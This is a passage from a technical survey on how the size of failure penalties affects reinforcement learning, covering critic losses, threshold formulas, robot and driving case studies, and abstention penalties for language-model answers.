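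The last remedy is *classification*. The designer divides a range of possible values into bins, and the critic learns a probability for each bin. Its value estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities. In the simplest version, called two-hot, a target of −2.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 for the bin at −2 and 0.3 for the bin at −3. HL-Gauss, the version that worked best for Farebrother and colleagues, spreads the probability over about six neighboring bins.

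The critic then trains with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Palenicek and colleagues show that the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's outputs is never longer than √2, however large the penalty. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured smaller and less variable gradients with HL-Gauss than with squared error. Unlike the Huber loss, two-hot still gives the right average for a rare penalty, because the critic can learn to give the lowest bin a probability of 1 in 10,000.

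HL-Gauss also beat squared error in about three quarters of the 60 Atari games that Farebrother and colleagues tested. It held up better when they added random noise to recorded rewards, although that noise was at most 1 and affected every step. Most of the advantage disappeared when the critic only had to evaluate a fixed policy from recorded data, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from handling changing targets better. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason for the improvement. They prove that absolute error is a better guide than squared error to how far a policy falls short of the best one, and that cross-entropy losses are better aligned with absolute error.

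The main drawback is that the designer has to choose the range in advance. Farebrother and colleagues used −10 to 10 for Atari, where the rewards were small. If the range doesn't include a return of −10,000, the algorithm has to put that return in the lowest bin, which amounts to clipping it. A range from −10,000 to 10 with 101 bins includes the penalty but makes each bin about 100 wide, so a difference of 2 between two routes is a 2% shift in probability. An error of 0.001 in the probability of the lowest bin changes the estimate by about 10. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) reports that HL-Gauss is hard to adapt to values that span several orders of magnitude.

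Researchers have begun to use such critics for language models. *Start Classifying* (2026) does so with a fixed range.

The delivery robot example shows which remedies change the stated trade-off. The robot's fast route earns 10 and fails once in 1,000 trips, its slow route earns 8 and fails once in 2,000, and staying put earns nothing. The table lists what an agent that learns perfectly would choose under each remedy.

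| Remedy | C = 1,000 | C = 8,000 | C = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast | Slow | Stay |
| Dividing all rewards by a constant | Fast | Slow | Stay |
| Pop-Art | Fast | Slow | Stay |
| Two-hot classification, range wide enough | Fast | Slow | Stay |
| Two-hot classification, range −10 to 10 | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Huber loss | Fast | Fast | Fast |
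| Logarithm of rewards | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Logarithm of value targets | Fast | Fast | Fast |

Reward clipping makes the two routes' rewards equal, so only their failure rates matter and the robot always chooses the slow route. In the other rows where the choice never changes, the rare penalty has shrunk so much that the robot ignores it. A designer who raised C to 20,000 and used the Huber loss to keep training stable would get a robot that behaves as if C were below 4,000. The Huber loss and the logarithm of value targets distort the choice only because failure is random here. If each route always had the same outcome, the critic would have no average to misestimate, so neither method would change the best choice.

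## Experiments that vary the penalty in simulated control tasks

In the narrow-path example, an agent that fell on half its attempts did better to stay put once C exceeded the reward of 8. The same reasoning gives a limit for any failure rate. Suppose an attempt earns R if it succeeds and costs C if it fails, the current policy fails with probability f, and standing still earns 0. An attempt is then worth (1 − f)R − fC on average, which is positive only if

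C < R(1 − f) / f.

With R = 1, the limit is 1 for an agent that fails half the time, 9 for one that fails once in 10 attempts, and 99 for one that fails once in 100. A penalty of 50 therefore gives the second agent a reason to stop trying, but not the third. All three may have the same optimal policy and still have different limits, because the limit depends only on how often the agent fails now.

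Long tasks have much lower limits. If an attempt takes 50 steps and the agent makes a fatal slip on 1% of them, it fails 39% of the time, and any penalty above about 1.5 makes standing still the better choice. If the slip rate is 0.1%, the limit is nearly 20. If it is 10%, the agent almost never succeeds and the limit is 0.005.

Penalizing inaction raises the limit. If standing still reduces the agent's reward by S over an episode, the limit becomes (R(1 − f) + S) / f. With R = 1 and S = 10, the agent that fails half the time should keep trying up to a failure penalty of 21.

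Enough practice also raises the limit. Suppose the failure rate starts at one half and halves with every 1,000 attempts. With R = 1 and C = 10, it takes about 2,500 attempts before trying yields a higher average reward than giving up. With C = 1,000, it takes about 9,000. A hundredfold increase in the penalty requires less than four times the practice, but until the agent has had that practice, it gets more reward on average by giving up.

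The formula treats trying as a single choice, but a real agent chooses at every step. An agent with a good critic may learn to avoid only the fatal step and continue the attempt. The limit therefore shows when an agent has a reason to stop trying, but the agent may still keep trying.

### Agents that stopped moving

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint robot arm to reach a target without hitting a round obstacle. At every step, the arm lost reward equal to its distance from the target, and it gained 2 if it was within 3 centimeters. An episode lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the arm collided with something. They used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They tried four penalties and averaged three runs with different random seeds.

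| Collision penalty | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 20 | It never learned to avoid collisions |
| 100 | About the same reward as at 200, with twice as many collisions |
| 200 | About the same reward as at 100, with half as many collisions |
| 1,000 | It collided less, but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets |

The smallest penalty, 20, may have been below the threshold. Some targets were out of reach, and the arm kept losing reward for its distance from them. If the distance is in meters and we ignore discounting, the arm would lose 30 over a full episode when the target was 15 centimeters beyond its reach. It would lose only 20 by crashing, which ends the episode, so crashing could be the better choice. Even with a target 40 centimeters beyond its reach, the arm would lose only 80, so the three larger penalties were probably all above the threshold.

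That makes the comparison between 200 and 1,000 close to a strict test of distortion, and the larger penalty produced a worse policy, as the formula would suggest. An arm can earn at most 400 per episode, by spending all 200 steps at the target. With a penalty of 1,000, trying can be worthwhile only if the arm collides on fewer than 29% of its attempts. With a penalty of 200, it can be worthwhile at any collision rate up to 67%. The real limits are lower because the arm needs time to reach the target.

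Under the largest penalty, staying near the start was probably the best option for an arm that still collided often, rather than the "optimal strategy" Pham and colleagues call it. The arm's inputs included the positions of the target and the obstacle, so a skilled policy could reach for targets when the way was clear and stay put otherwise. That policy would collect more reward and could avoid the penalty entirely.

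Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, saw something similar in simulated pedestrians trained with PPO. Each pedestrian had to cross a crowded scene and received the penalty for every step it spent in collision. The researchers tested penalties up to 20 in a scene where 50 pedestrians crossed at the intersection of two corridors. Up to a penalty of 1, collisions and energy use changed about as expected. At 20, most pedestrians stood still. Average energy use was then the lowest of all the settings, so a designer judging by that measure alone would have picked the worst policy.

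The paper's standard reward settings help explain why the trouble appeared between penalties of 1 and 20. A pedestrian that crosses successfully earns 10 for arriving and up to about 20 for the distance it covers. One that stands still loses about 1 per step for not walking at the preferred speed, or about 200 over a 200-step episode. Without discounting, crossing earns about 230 more than standing still. With a penalty of 20 per step of contact, about 12 steps of contact (one second of simulated time) cancel that advantage. With a penalty of 1, it would take about 230 steps, which is longer than the episode.

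In a smaller scene, with 12 pedestrians crossing a circle, the best penalty was about 0.05. Larger and smaller penalties made the pedestrians worse at reaching their destinations. The standing-still calculation doesn't explain why performance fell so soon above 0.05. The algorithm's other settings may be the reason. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose them by testing 150 combinations for each design in a 12-pedestrian circle, with the penalty fixed at 0.05, so those settings may suit that penalty best. Retuning the algorithm for each penalty might have revealed a wider range of good values.

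### A drone that could not stand still

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the penalty for a simulated quadrotor drone that had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. The drone received a reward of up to 1 per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. They subtracted the penalty from its reward on every step in which it broke a limit on its position, speed or angle, but let the episode continue. They used PPO with five seeds per penalty and tested each policy from 100 starting points. In some tests they added a safety filter, a program that corrects an action if it would break a limit. The returns below leave out the penalties.

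| Penalty per step | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 208 | 229 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| 1 | 199 | 207 | 75% |

The differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs and starting points, which was between 10 and 17 in every case. The lower return at a penalty of 1 is also not clear evidence of distortion, because the position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. As the penalty rises, the best policy therefore cuts the corners and gives up some reward.

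Above a penalty of 1, training did not converge. At those penalties, a step that breaks a limit always gets less reward than one that doesn't, because the reward for staying on the path is at most 1. Raising the penalty further therefore probably changes the optimum little, so the failure to converge is more likely to be distortion than anything in the table. The cause may differ from the one in the arm task, because a drone has to fly well just to stay within its limits and can't easily avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Early in training, a drone that breaks a limit on four steps out of five is penalized almost constantly, and a large penalty can mask the small differences in reward between good and bad flying.

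Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues could raise the penalty much further when the safety filter was active during training. The filter corrected dangerous actions before the drone carried them out, and the penalty was the squared size of each correction multiplied by a weight. They tried weights from 0.1 to 100. All the runs converged, and the return at a weight of 100 was only 5% below the best. Because this penalty grows with the size of the correction, a weight of 100 is not equivalent to a fixed penalty of 100. The filter also kept violations to about 0.2% of training steps, so the drone had few of the failures that are normal early in training.

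A fixed penalty of 1 worked well on an easier task. A second set of policies, trained in simulation and then flown on a real drone, had to follow a flat figure eight while a conventional controller handled the low-level flying. With the filter on in flight, the average return over five flights was 312 with a penalty of 1 and 264 without a penalty, out of a possible 375. Without a penalty, these policies broke a limit on 48% of training steps, compared with 83% in the harder task, so the same penalty applied less often to begin with.

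### Larger penalties that slowed learning

The lava gridworld experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues distinguishes how fast an agent learns from how good its final policy is. The agent has to walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and on a quarter of its moves a random action replaces the one it chose. They used tabular Q-learning with ε = 0.1, tried lava penalties from 0 to 5, and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each.

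For each penalty, they measured how long the agent took to converge and how often the converged policy ended in the lava. Small penalties gave unsafe policies. They report slower convergence with large penalties, but not a worse final policy.

Exploration collapse is unlikely here because an agent loses 0.1 on every step, even if it stands still, and the table keeps the lava's low value from spreading to other actions. The slower learning probably comes from noise. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single accidental slip at C = 5 lowers the estimate for an action by about 0.5, half the reward for reaching the goal.

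Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off in neural-network agents that controlled simulated walking and running robots. Their algorithm normally sets the penalty from their bound, but in one experiment they fixed it at several values. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer falls and other violations during training, but the agent took longer to learn to earn reward.

The standard versions of several of these tasks include a constant bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it so that the ordinary reward would not already encourage safety. Without the bonus, standing still earns roughly 0, so the robots give up less by risking a fall and should be more willing to move.

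### A small penalty for an agent that could already do the task

In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) added a collision penalty when the agent already had considerable skill. RING is a policy that steers many kinds of robot through a house to find an object. It first learned to imitate expert routes, then practiced with reinforcement learning, using a version of PPO. Finding the object earned a reward of 10, and each step subtracted 0.01. The paper compares a version with no collision penalty to one with a penalty of 0.1, using 2,000 simulated robot bodies in 2,000 scenes.

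The penalty cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of episodes without a collision from 47% to 61%. The success rate fell from 67.6% to 66.3%. If each version made one attempt per scene, that drop could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a penalty can improve safety while barely reducing task performance. But the formula also predicts the least trouble in this situation. One success offsets 100 collisions, and the policy had already learned from the imitation stage to take routes away from obstacles. We can't infer from a penalty of 0.1 how the same robot would respond to a penalty of 100, or how an untrained one would respond to either.

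### Penalties that change during training

A designer can also let the algorithm set the penalty. *Lagrangian methods* start from a limit d on the expected cost of failures, J. The agent maximizes its return minus λJ, where λ is a multiplier that plays the role of C. After each batch, the algorithm updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d)),

where η is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it is below it.

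In principle this protects an untrained agent, because λ can start near 0 and grow while the agent learns. But λ rises fastest when the agent fails most, so it can still grow faster than the agent improves. The earlier agent's failure rate starts at one half and halves every 1,000 attempts. Suppose R = 1, a failure costs 1, d = 0 and λ is updated after every attempt. If η = 0.001, λ levels off at about 0.7 and never reaches the point where giving up is better. If η = 0.1, λ passes that point after about 20 attempts and stays above it until the agent has made about 5,000, which an agent that gave up in the meantime would never do.

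With a limit of zero, the multiplier can never come down, because the measured cost is never negative. Researchers often choose this limit when they want no failures at all. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare safe learning algorithms on simulated robots. In one task, a robot that moves like a point on a plane had to reach goals while avoiding eight circular hazards. An ordinary TRPO agent, which ignored the hazards, ended with an average cost of 0.54 per episode. TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier ended only slightly lower, at 0.51. The paper's own method, which limits the worst violation in an episode instead of the total, reached 0.14. All three earned about the same reward. These are averages over only two seeds.

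The multiplier may have been too small. Its listed learning rate is 0.005. At a cost of about 0.5 per episode, one update per training epoch would add only 0.0025 to the multiplier each time, or 0.5 over the 200 epochs of training.

Zhao and colleagues then scaled the multiplier up by several factors to see whether a heavier penalty would solve the problem. As the factor increased, the robot's cost fell significantly, but its reward converged much more slowly. Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off with a fixed penalty, so letting the algorithm adjust the multiplier did not remove it.

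Lagrangian methods also require the designer to choose numbers. When Thomas and colleagues tuned one for comparison with their own algorithm, they tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for one of its parameters. The best value was 1,000 for two of their four robots and 1 for the other two. Their penalty-based algorithm matched or beat the rewards of this and three other safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. But it also used a learned model of the robot, which the other methods lacked, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the results.

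Nangue Tasse and colleagues made a closer comparison in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. They modified one task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They trained four agents with ten seeds each: ordinary TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, CPO (constrained policy optimization, which tries to stay within a cost limit at every update), and TRPO with their own estimate of the Minmax penalty. The Lagrangian and CPO agents had a cost limit of zero.

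The first three agents earned high rewards on short, risky routes and collided often. The agent with the Minmax estimate collided far less and still learned to reach the goal. It earned less reward than the other three, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute to its longer routes in a task that rewards movement toward the goal.

This result is evidence that penalties are not always inferior to constraints, but it doesn't support using a large fixed penalty. The estimated penalty depends on the gap between the agent's highest and lowest predicted values, so it is small before the agent has found any reward and grows as the agent discovers how much reward is available. The only fixed penalty in the comparison was the −1 that ended an episode, and it was too small to prevent collisions.

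A Lagrangian method did badly again in *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026). The agents in this study balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart or hover a drone, and at each decision they also choose how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits earn more reward. A safety layer replaces any action it predicts will be dangerous. The agent receives a penalty of 100 for each replaced action and 1,000 for a violation that ends the episode.

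Haroon and colleagues compared a DQN agent trained this way with one that used a Lagrangian multiplier for the same danger test. The Lagrangian agent's waits were 21 to 52% shorter, but its rate of hard safety violations was as high as 35% even at its best point in training. The safety layer accounts for much of the difference in waiting time, since removing it from the main agent shortened that agent's waits by 21 to 46%. The violations are stronger evidence against the Lagrangian method, though a program that blocks dangerous actions has an obvious advantage over one that only penalizes them.

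The same study shows that a fixed penalty can suit one algorithm and not another. On the pendulum, DQN learned to wait 0.40 seconds on average. PPO reached 0.09 seconds at best, and at every setting it either fell back to the shortest possible wait or kept triggering the safety layer. Haroon and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of the penalties. DQN stores past experience and can learn from one failure many times, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates. This explanation is plausible, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which also reuses old data, did well too. But Haroon and colleagues did not try smaller penalties, so PPO may have struggled for other reasons.

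### Slower learning or a worse final policy

Telling slower learning from distortion requires training long enough for the agent to catch up, and not all of these studies did.

| Study | Amount of training | What it shows about large penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues, lava | 10,000 episodes, with results measured after convergence | Slower learning, with no reported harm to the final policy |
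| Zhao and colleagues | 6 million steps; rewards usually converge after about 1 million | Slower learning; any effect on the final reward is less clear |
| Thomas and colleagues | Not long enough to settle the question | Slower learning, and possibly a lower final reward |
| Pham and colleagues | 15,000 episodes | A worse policy at the end of training |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | 1,000 rounds of PPO in the main experiments, meant to allow convergence | A worse policy at the end of training |
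| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | No convergence above a penalty of 1 | A failure to learn, of unknown duration |

When an agent has almost stopped trying a task, it is hard to tell whether it is learning slowly or permanently stuck. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 more attempts to become good enough that trying yields more reward than not trying. An agent that tries in one episode out of ten needs 10,000 episodes to get there, and one that tries in one out of a thousand needs a million. In an experiment of 15,000 episodes, the first would look slow and the second permanently stuck, although they differ only in how often they try. The second agent's failures also keep making it try less, so more training may not help.

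The robot arm is the clearest case of distortion among these experiments, because a smaller penalty that was probably also above the threshold produced a better policy with the same algorithm, network and number of episodes. But this was one simple task with three seeds. Nobody continued the run to see whether the arm would eventually start reaching again, or tried the penalty of 1,000 on an arm that had already learned to avoid the obstacle. If the formula is right, that arm would have kept reaching for its targets.

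## Failures reported from robot and driving projects

Engineers who build robots rarely test a range of penalty sizes. When a penalty stops a robot from learning, they usually change it and mention the problem in a sentence or two. These remarks show that a failure can happen, but not how often, and they seldom isolate the cause.

### Robots that stand still

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot, in simulation to follow commands for speed and direction. They penalized joint torque and joint speed, among other things, so that it would move smoothly and save energy. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties were low and stood still when they were high. Their explanation is that when movement is heavily penalized, standing still is already a good local minimum, meaning a policy that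 no small change improves.

They solved the problem by phasing the charges in. They multiplied them by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and rose after every training iteration by the rule

k ← k^0.997.

The factor reached 0.5 after about 180 iterations and 0.9 after about 810. The reward for following commands stayed at full size, so the robot learned to walk first and to walk efficiently later. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing a starting value low enough that the robot doesn't tend to stand still, which they say is easy to judge from the first hundred iterations. Policies trained this way worked on the real robot, and one ran at 1.5 meters per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record.

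This suggests that the final rewards alone did not decide what the robot learned, since it kept walking once the penalties had risen nearly to full size. But Hwangbo and colleagues don't report a run with the same penalties at full size from the start. The penalties were also for using torque, which the robot needs to walk, rather than for failures such as falling, which a skilled robot can avoid.

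The same project also had the opposite problem. When the robot's penalty grew in proportion to its error in following a command, its early errors were penalized so heavily that it scored better by falling, which ended the attempt with a penalty of 1. Hwangbo and colleagues switched to a penalty that levels off for large errors. A larger penalty for falling might also have worked.

In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated boat to follow a path while steering around obstacles. They expected the boat to stand still under their first reward formula, because it could wait in a safe place for a reward of zero. To prevent this, they added a penalty at every time step, set so that a boat moving perfectly along a clear path at a tenth of its top speed would receive a net reward of zero.

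A weight λ between 0 and 1 set how much following the path mattered relative to avoiding obstacles. The boat received a fixed penalty of 1.2λ per step, and a collision gave a reward of −2,000 × (1 − λ) and ended the episode. With λ = 0.5 and no obstacles nearby, the boat's net reward per step was about 0.9 at full speed on the path and about −0.6 if it waited far from the path. A collision gave −1,000. Meyer and colleagues don't report any run in which the boat stood still, so this is evidence only that designers worry about the problem.

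The researchers trained one network with PPO, drawing a new λ for each episode and giving its value to the agent, and then tested nine values in 100 episodes each. At λ = 0.1, where the collision penalty was 1,800, the boat reached the goal in 95% of episodes and strayed 27 meters from the path on average. At λ = 0.000001, where the collision penalty was almost 2,000 and the penalty for each time step was negligible, it reached the goal in every episode but strayed 81 meters on average. So the heavy penalty made the boat take wide detours but didn't make it stop moving. The boat had probably learned to sail in episodes with a larger λ, so one trained only at the smallest value might have behaved differently.

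The documentation for ML-Agents, a toolkit from the game-engine company Unity, also warns that excessive negative rewards can keep an agent from learning any meaningful behavior. It recommends that a single reward usually have a magnitude of no more than 1. This advice is a rule of thumb and doesn't distinguish one rare, heavy penalty from small penalties at every step, though the ANYmal project had trouble with the small penalties.

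### Whether the penalty or the lost experience does the harm

At λ = 1, Meyer and colleagues' boat received no direct penalty for a collision, yet it still reached the goal in 87% of episodes, perhaps partly because a collision ended the episode and the boat could earn no more reward on the rest of the route. Ending an episode also prevents the agent from seeing what lies beyond the obstacle. When a project uses both a large penalty and an immediate reset, either could be slowing the learning.

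*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target behind two pillars it could not see. In preliminary runs, collisions terminated the episode, and the arm ended up colliding in every episode.

The penalty may have caused this by being too small rather than too harsh. The arm lost reward for its distance from the target and another 0.05 for each step, and the step penalty alone comes to 5 over a full episode of 100 steps. In the main experiments, the collision penalty was only 0.2. If the preliminary runs used the same value, an arm that didn't yet know how to reach the target would lose far less by hitting a pillar at once than by continuing to the end of the episode. Crashes may also have cut short the experience the arm needed to learn. The straight line to every target ran through at least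 one pillar, so an arm that headed directly for the target would crash before getting there and never collect the reward of 5 for arriving.

In the main experiments, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars but penalized it for each step inside one. He then trained it with larger penalties and, separately, with an extra penalty for coming within 8 centimeters of a pillar. The pillars had a radius of 3 centimeters during training. "Safe success" in the table means reaching the target without touching a pillar.

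| Charge per step inside a pillar | Training runs | Safe success, same pillars | Average clearance | Safe success, pillar radius 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 92.5% | 9.6 mm | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 94.8% | 9.9 mm | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 90.2% | 17.3 mm | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus the charge for coming close | 30 | 94.3% | 47.9 mm | 89.4% |

The arm still learned when the penalty was 50 times larger, and its collision rate with the original pillars fell from 6.5% to 1.0%. But the share of episodes in which it neither collided nor reached the target rose from about 1% to about 9%. The arm may have become slightly overcautious, though with only ten runs at the larger penalty, the rise could also be chance. Hao warns that a much larger penalty might outweigh the reward for reaching the target, but he did not test one.

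Raising the contact penalty was also a poor way to get a safety margin. The arm avoids that penalty equally whether it misses a pillar by a millimeter or by 5 centimeters, so it has little incentive to keep its distance. The penalty for coming close adds that incentive by deliberately changing which policy is best.

In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty fixed and varied how many collisions triggered a reset. They used soft actor-critic (SAC) to train simulated wheeled robots to reach a goal among obstacles, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 10 for each collision. In the standard version, the first collision ended the episode. In the others, the robot could continue from where it had crashed until it had collided 2, 3, 5, 10 or 50 times. The critic's target for a collision was −10 in every version, because its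 updates still treated each collision as the end of the episode.

With a budget of two collisions, the robots reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with the standard immediate reset. After 50,000 steps, they succeeded in 96% of tests, compared with 93% with the immediate reset. On an unfamiliar map, the rates were 80% and 74%. These figures are averages over ten training runs. The penalty was the same in both versions, so the immediate reset must have caused some of the delay.

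More retries weren't always better. With a budget of 50, the success rate stayed below the standard version's throughout training. Wang and colleagues think the robots got stuck against obstacles and filled their stored experience with near-copies of the same crash. When the researchers discarded collisions in which the robot's heading had barely changed since the previous step, the budget's size mattered much less.

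Experience lost when episodes end early can't explain every failure blamed on a large penalty. Pham and colleagues' robot arm restarted after a collision at every penalty they tried, yet it ignored its targets only at 1,000. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone kept flying after breaking a limit, but its training still failed to converge at penalties above 1. Wang and colleagues show that resets matter too, but they used only one penalty. An experiment that varied both the penalty and the reset rule could show how much each contributes, and whether a large penalty does more damage when a collision also ends the episode.

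### Crash penalties that were too small

In most published driving research, the penalties are too light rather than too heavy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning. They worked out ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the papers' authors, and could calculate the accepted crash risk for nine.

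Knox and colleagues compared three outcomes for a car: it reaches its destination, it drives well but crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Most people would rank success first, staying parked second, and crashing last. The researchers then asked how likely success must be for driving to have a higher expected reward than staying parked.

One example is a 2018 project by Isele and colleagues, in which a car had to cross an intersection. It received 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers 20 meters, and that a parked car waits out the 20-second limit. Without discounting, the returns are

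- 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a successful crossing,
- −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 for a crash halfway,
- −1 for staying parked.

If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835. The reward function therefore favors driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six, or about once every 110 meters.

This reward function was one of the two strictest of the nine. The other seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked, though one of those was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 for each meter of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for a complete wreck. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometer route would score 501, compared with 0 for a parked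 car. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could score higher than a parked one while crashing about once per kilometer, 2,000 times as often as they estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

These figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, but the gap is too large for those assumptions to matter much. A successful drive in CARLA scored 1,003, so a car that could finish the route still scored much higher by finishing than by crashing. The low penalty matters when the car has to weigh risk against progress, for example when deciding whether to pull out into a gap in traffic.

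Knox and colleagues don't quote any designer giving a reason for a low collision penalty, so it is unclear whether the designers had tried larger penalties and found that their cars stopped driving. The designers behind eight papers did describe their process, and all had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Knox and colleagues interpret the low penalties as partly a way around the difficulty of exploration.

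If designers lower a large penalty after it produces a motionless car, and report only the lower one, the published penalties are a biased sample. But a designer who never worked out what crash rate the penalty makes acceptable could choose the same number without seeing any failure. Such an oversight is also plausible, because reward design gets little attention in this field, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes.

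The intersection example shows how large a realistic penalty would be. A successful crossing is worth 1.8 more than staying parked, and a crash with a penalty of C is worth C − 0.9 less. If the car makes N successful crossings for every crash, driving is worthwhile only when

C < 1.8N + 0.9.

A car as safe as the drunk teenagers, who had a collision about every 2,000 kilometers, would complete 100,000 crossings of 20 meters for each crash. To reject any car less safe than that, a reward function that gives 1 for each successful crossing would need a crash penalty of about 180,000. Under that penalty, an untrained car that crashes on half its trips would score higher by staying parked, and so would a fairly good one that crashes once in 10,000 trips.

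Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy penalty could leave a car stuck in a policy of not moving. They propose starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the weight on collisions gradually during training until it reaches its true value. They didn't test either proposal. The second resembles what Hwangbo and colleagues did with the penalty for movement when training ANYmal, but their schedule kept the penalty for a fall at 1 throughout.

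## Penalties for wrong answers in language-model training

No language model can answer every question correctly, whereas a skilled robot can often do its job without ever falling. Developers who penalize wrong answers therefore usually let the model abstain. The common scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know." Here λ is the size of the penalty, as C was for robots.

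If the model's answer is correct with probability q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.82 for λ = 4.5, 0.9 for λ = 9 and 0.99 for λ = 100. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training models with this rule and suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis.

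A larger λ is meant to change the best policy. Every answer carries some risk, as every route did for the delivery robot, so a model that answers fewer questions at λ = 9 than at λ = 1 may be doing what its developers want. Distortion here means that the trained model abstains on questions where q is above λ/(1 + λ), or answers questions where q is below that threshold.

### The case for penalizing wrong answers

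Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up partly because tests reward guessing. Most tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know," so a model that abstains when unsure ranks below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They also asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

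Some of these errors come from missing knowledge. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. A penalty for wrong answers can encourage the model to abstain, though it can't supply the missing dates.

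*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that each test question state a required confidence t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. This is the threshold formula solved for the penalty λ, so t = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and t = 0.9 gives 9. For t = 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers in a similar way. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, said in a talk of the same title that wrong answers could score "as negative as you want," depending on the target confidence.

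This proposal is about how to test models, but other researchers have since used the same rule as a training reward, usually with a fixed λ. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action* that the rule can be a bad training signal even if it ranks finished models fairly.

### How a model can stop answering

Suppose the model answers a question with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where the single number v represents its tendency to answer. The average reward from answering is m = (1 + λ)q − λ, so the expected reward is p · m. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), so the gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p) · m.

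The KL penalty is supposed to keep the model close to its starting point, v₀. For a choice between two options, its gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p), so the combined gradient is

p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model stops answering, any gradient that would make it start again shrinks, and the gradient toward its original behavior shrinks equally fast. A bonus for randomness doesn't help, because its gradient also vanishes.

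If every question had its own v, this would only slow learning. The two terms in the brackets balance at v = v₀ + m/β, so with a small β the model would end up answering the questions where m is positive and abstaining on the rest. Che and colleagues prove this. Like Massiani and colleagues' proof about safe states, the guarantee depends on separate entries, but a neural network shares its weights across questions.

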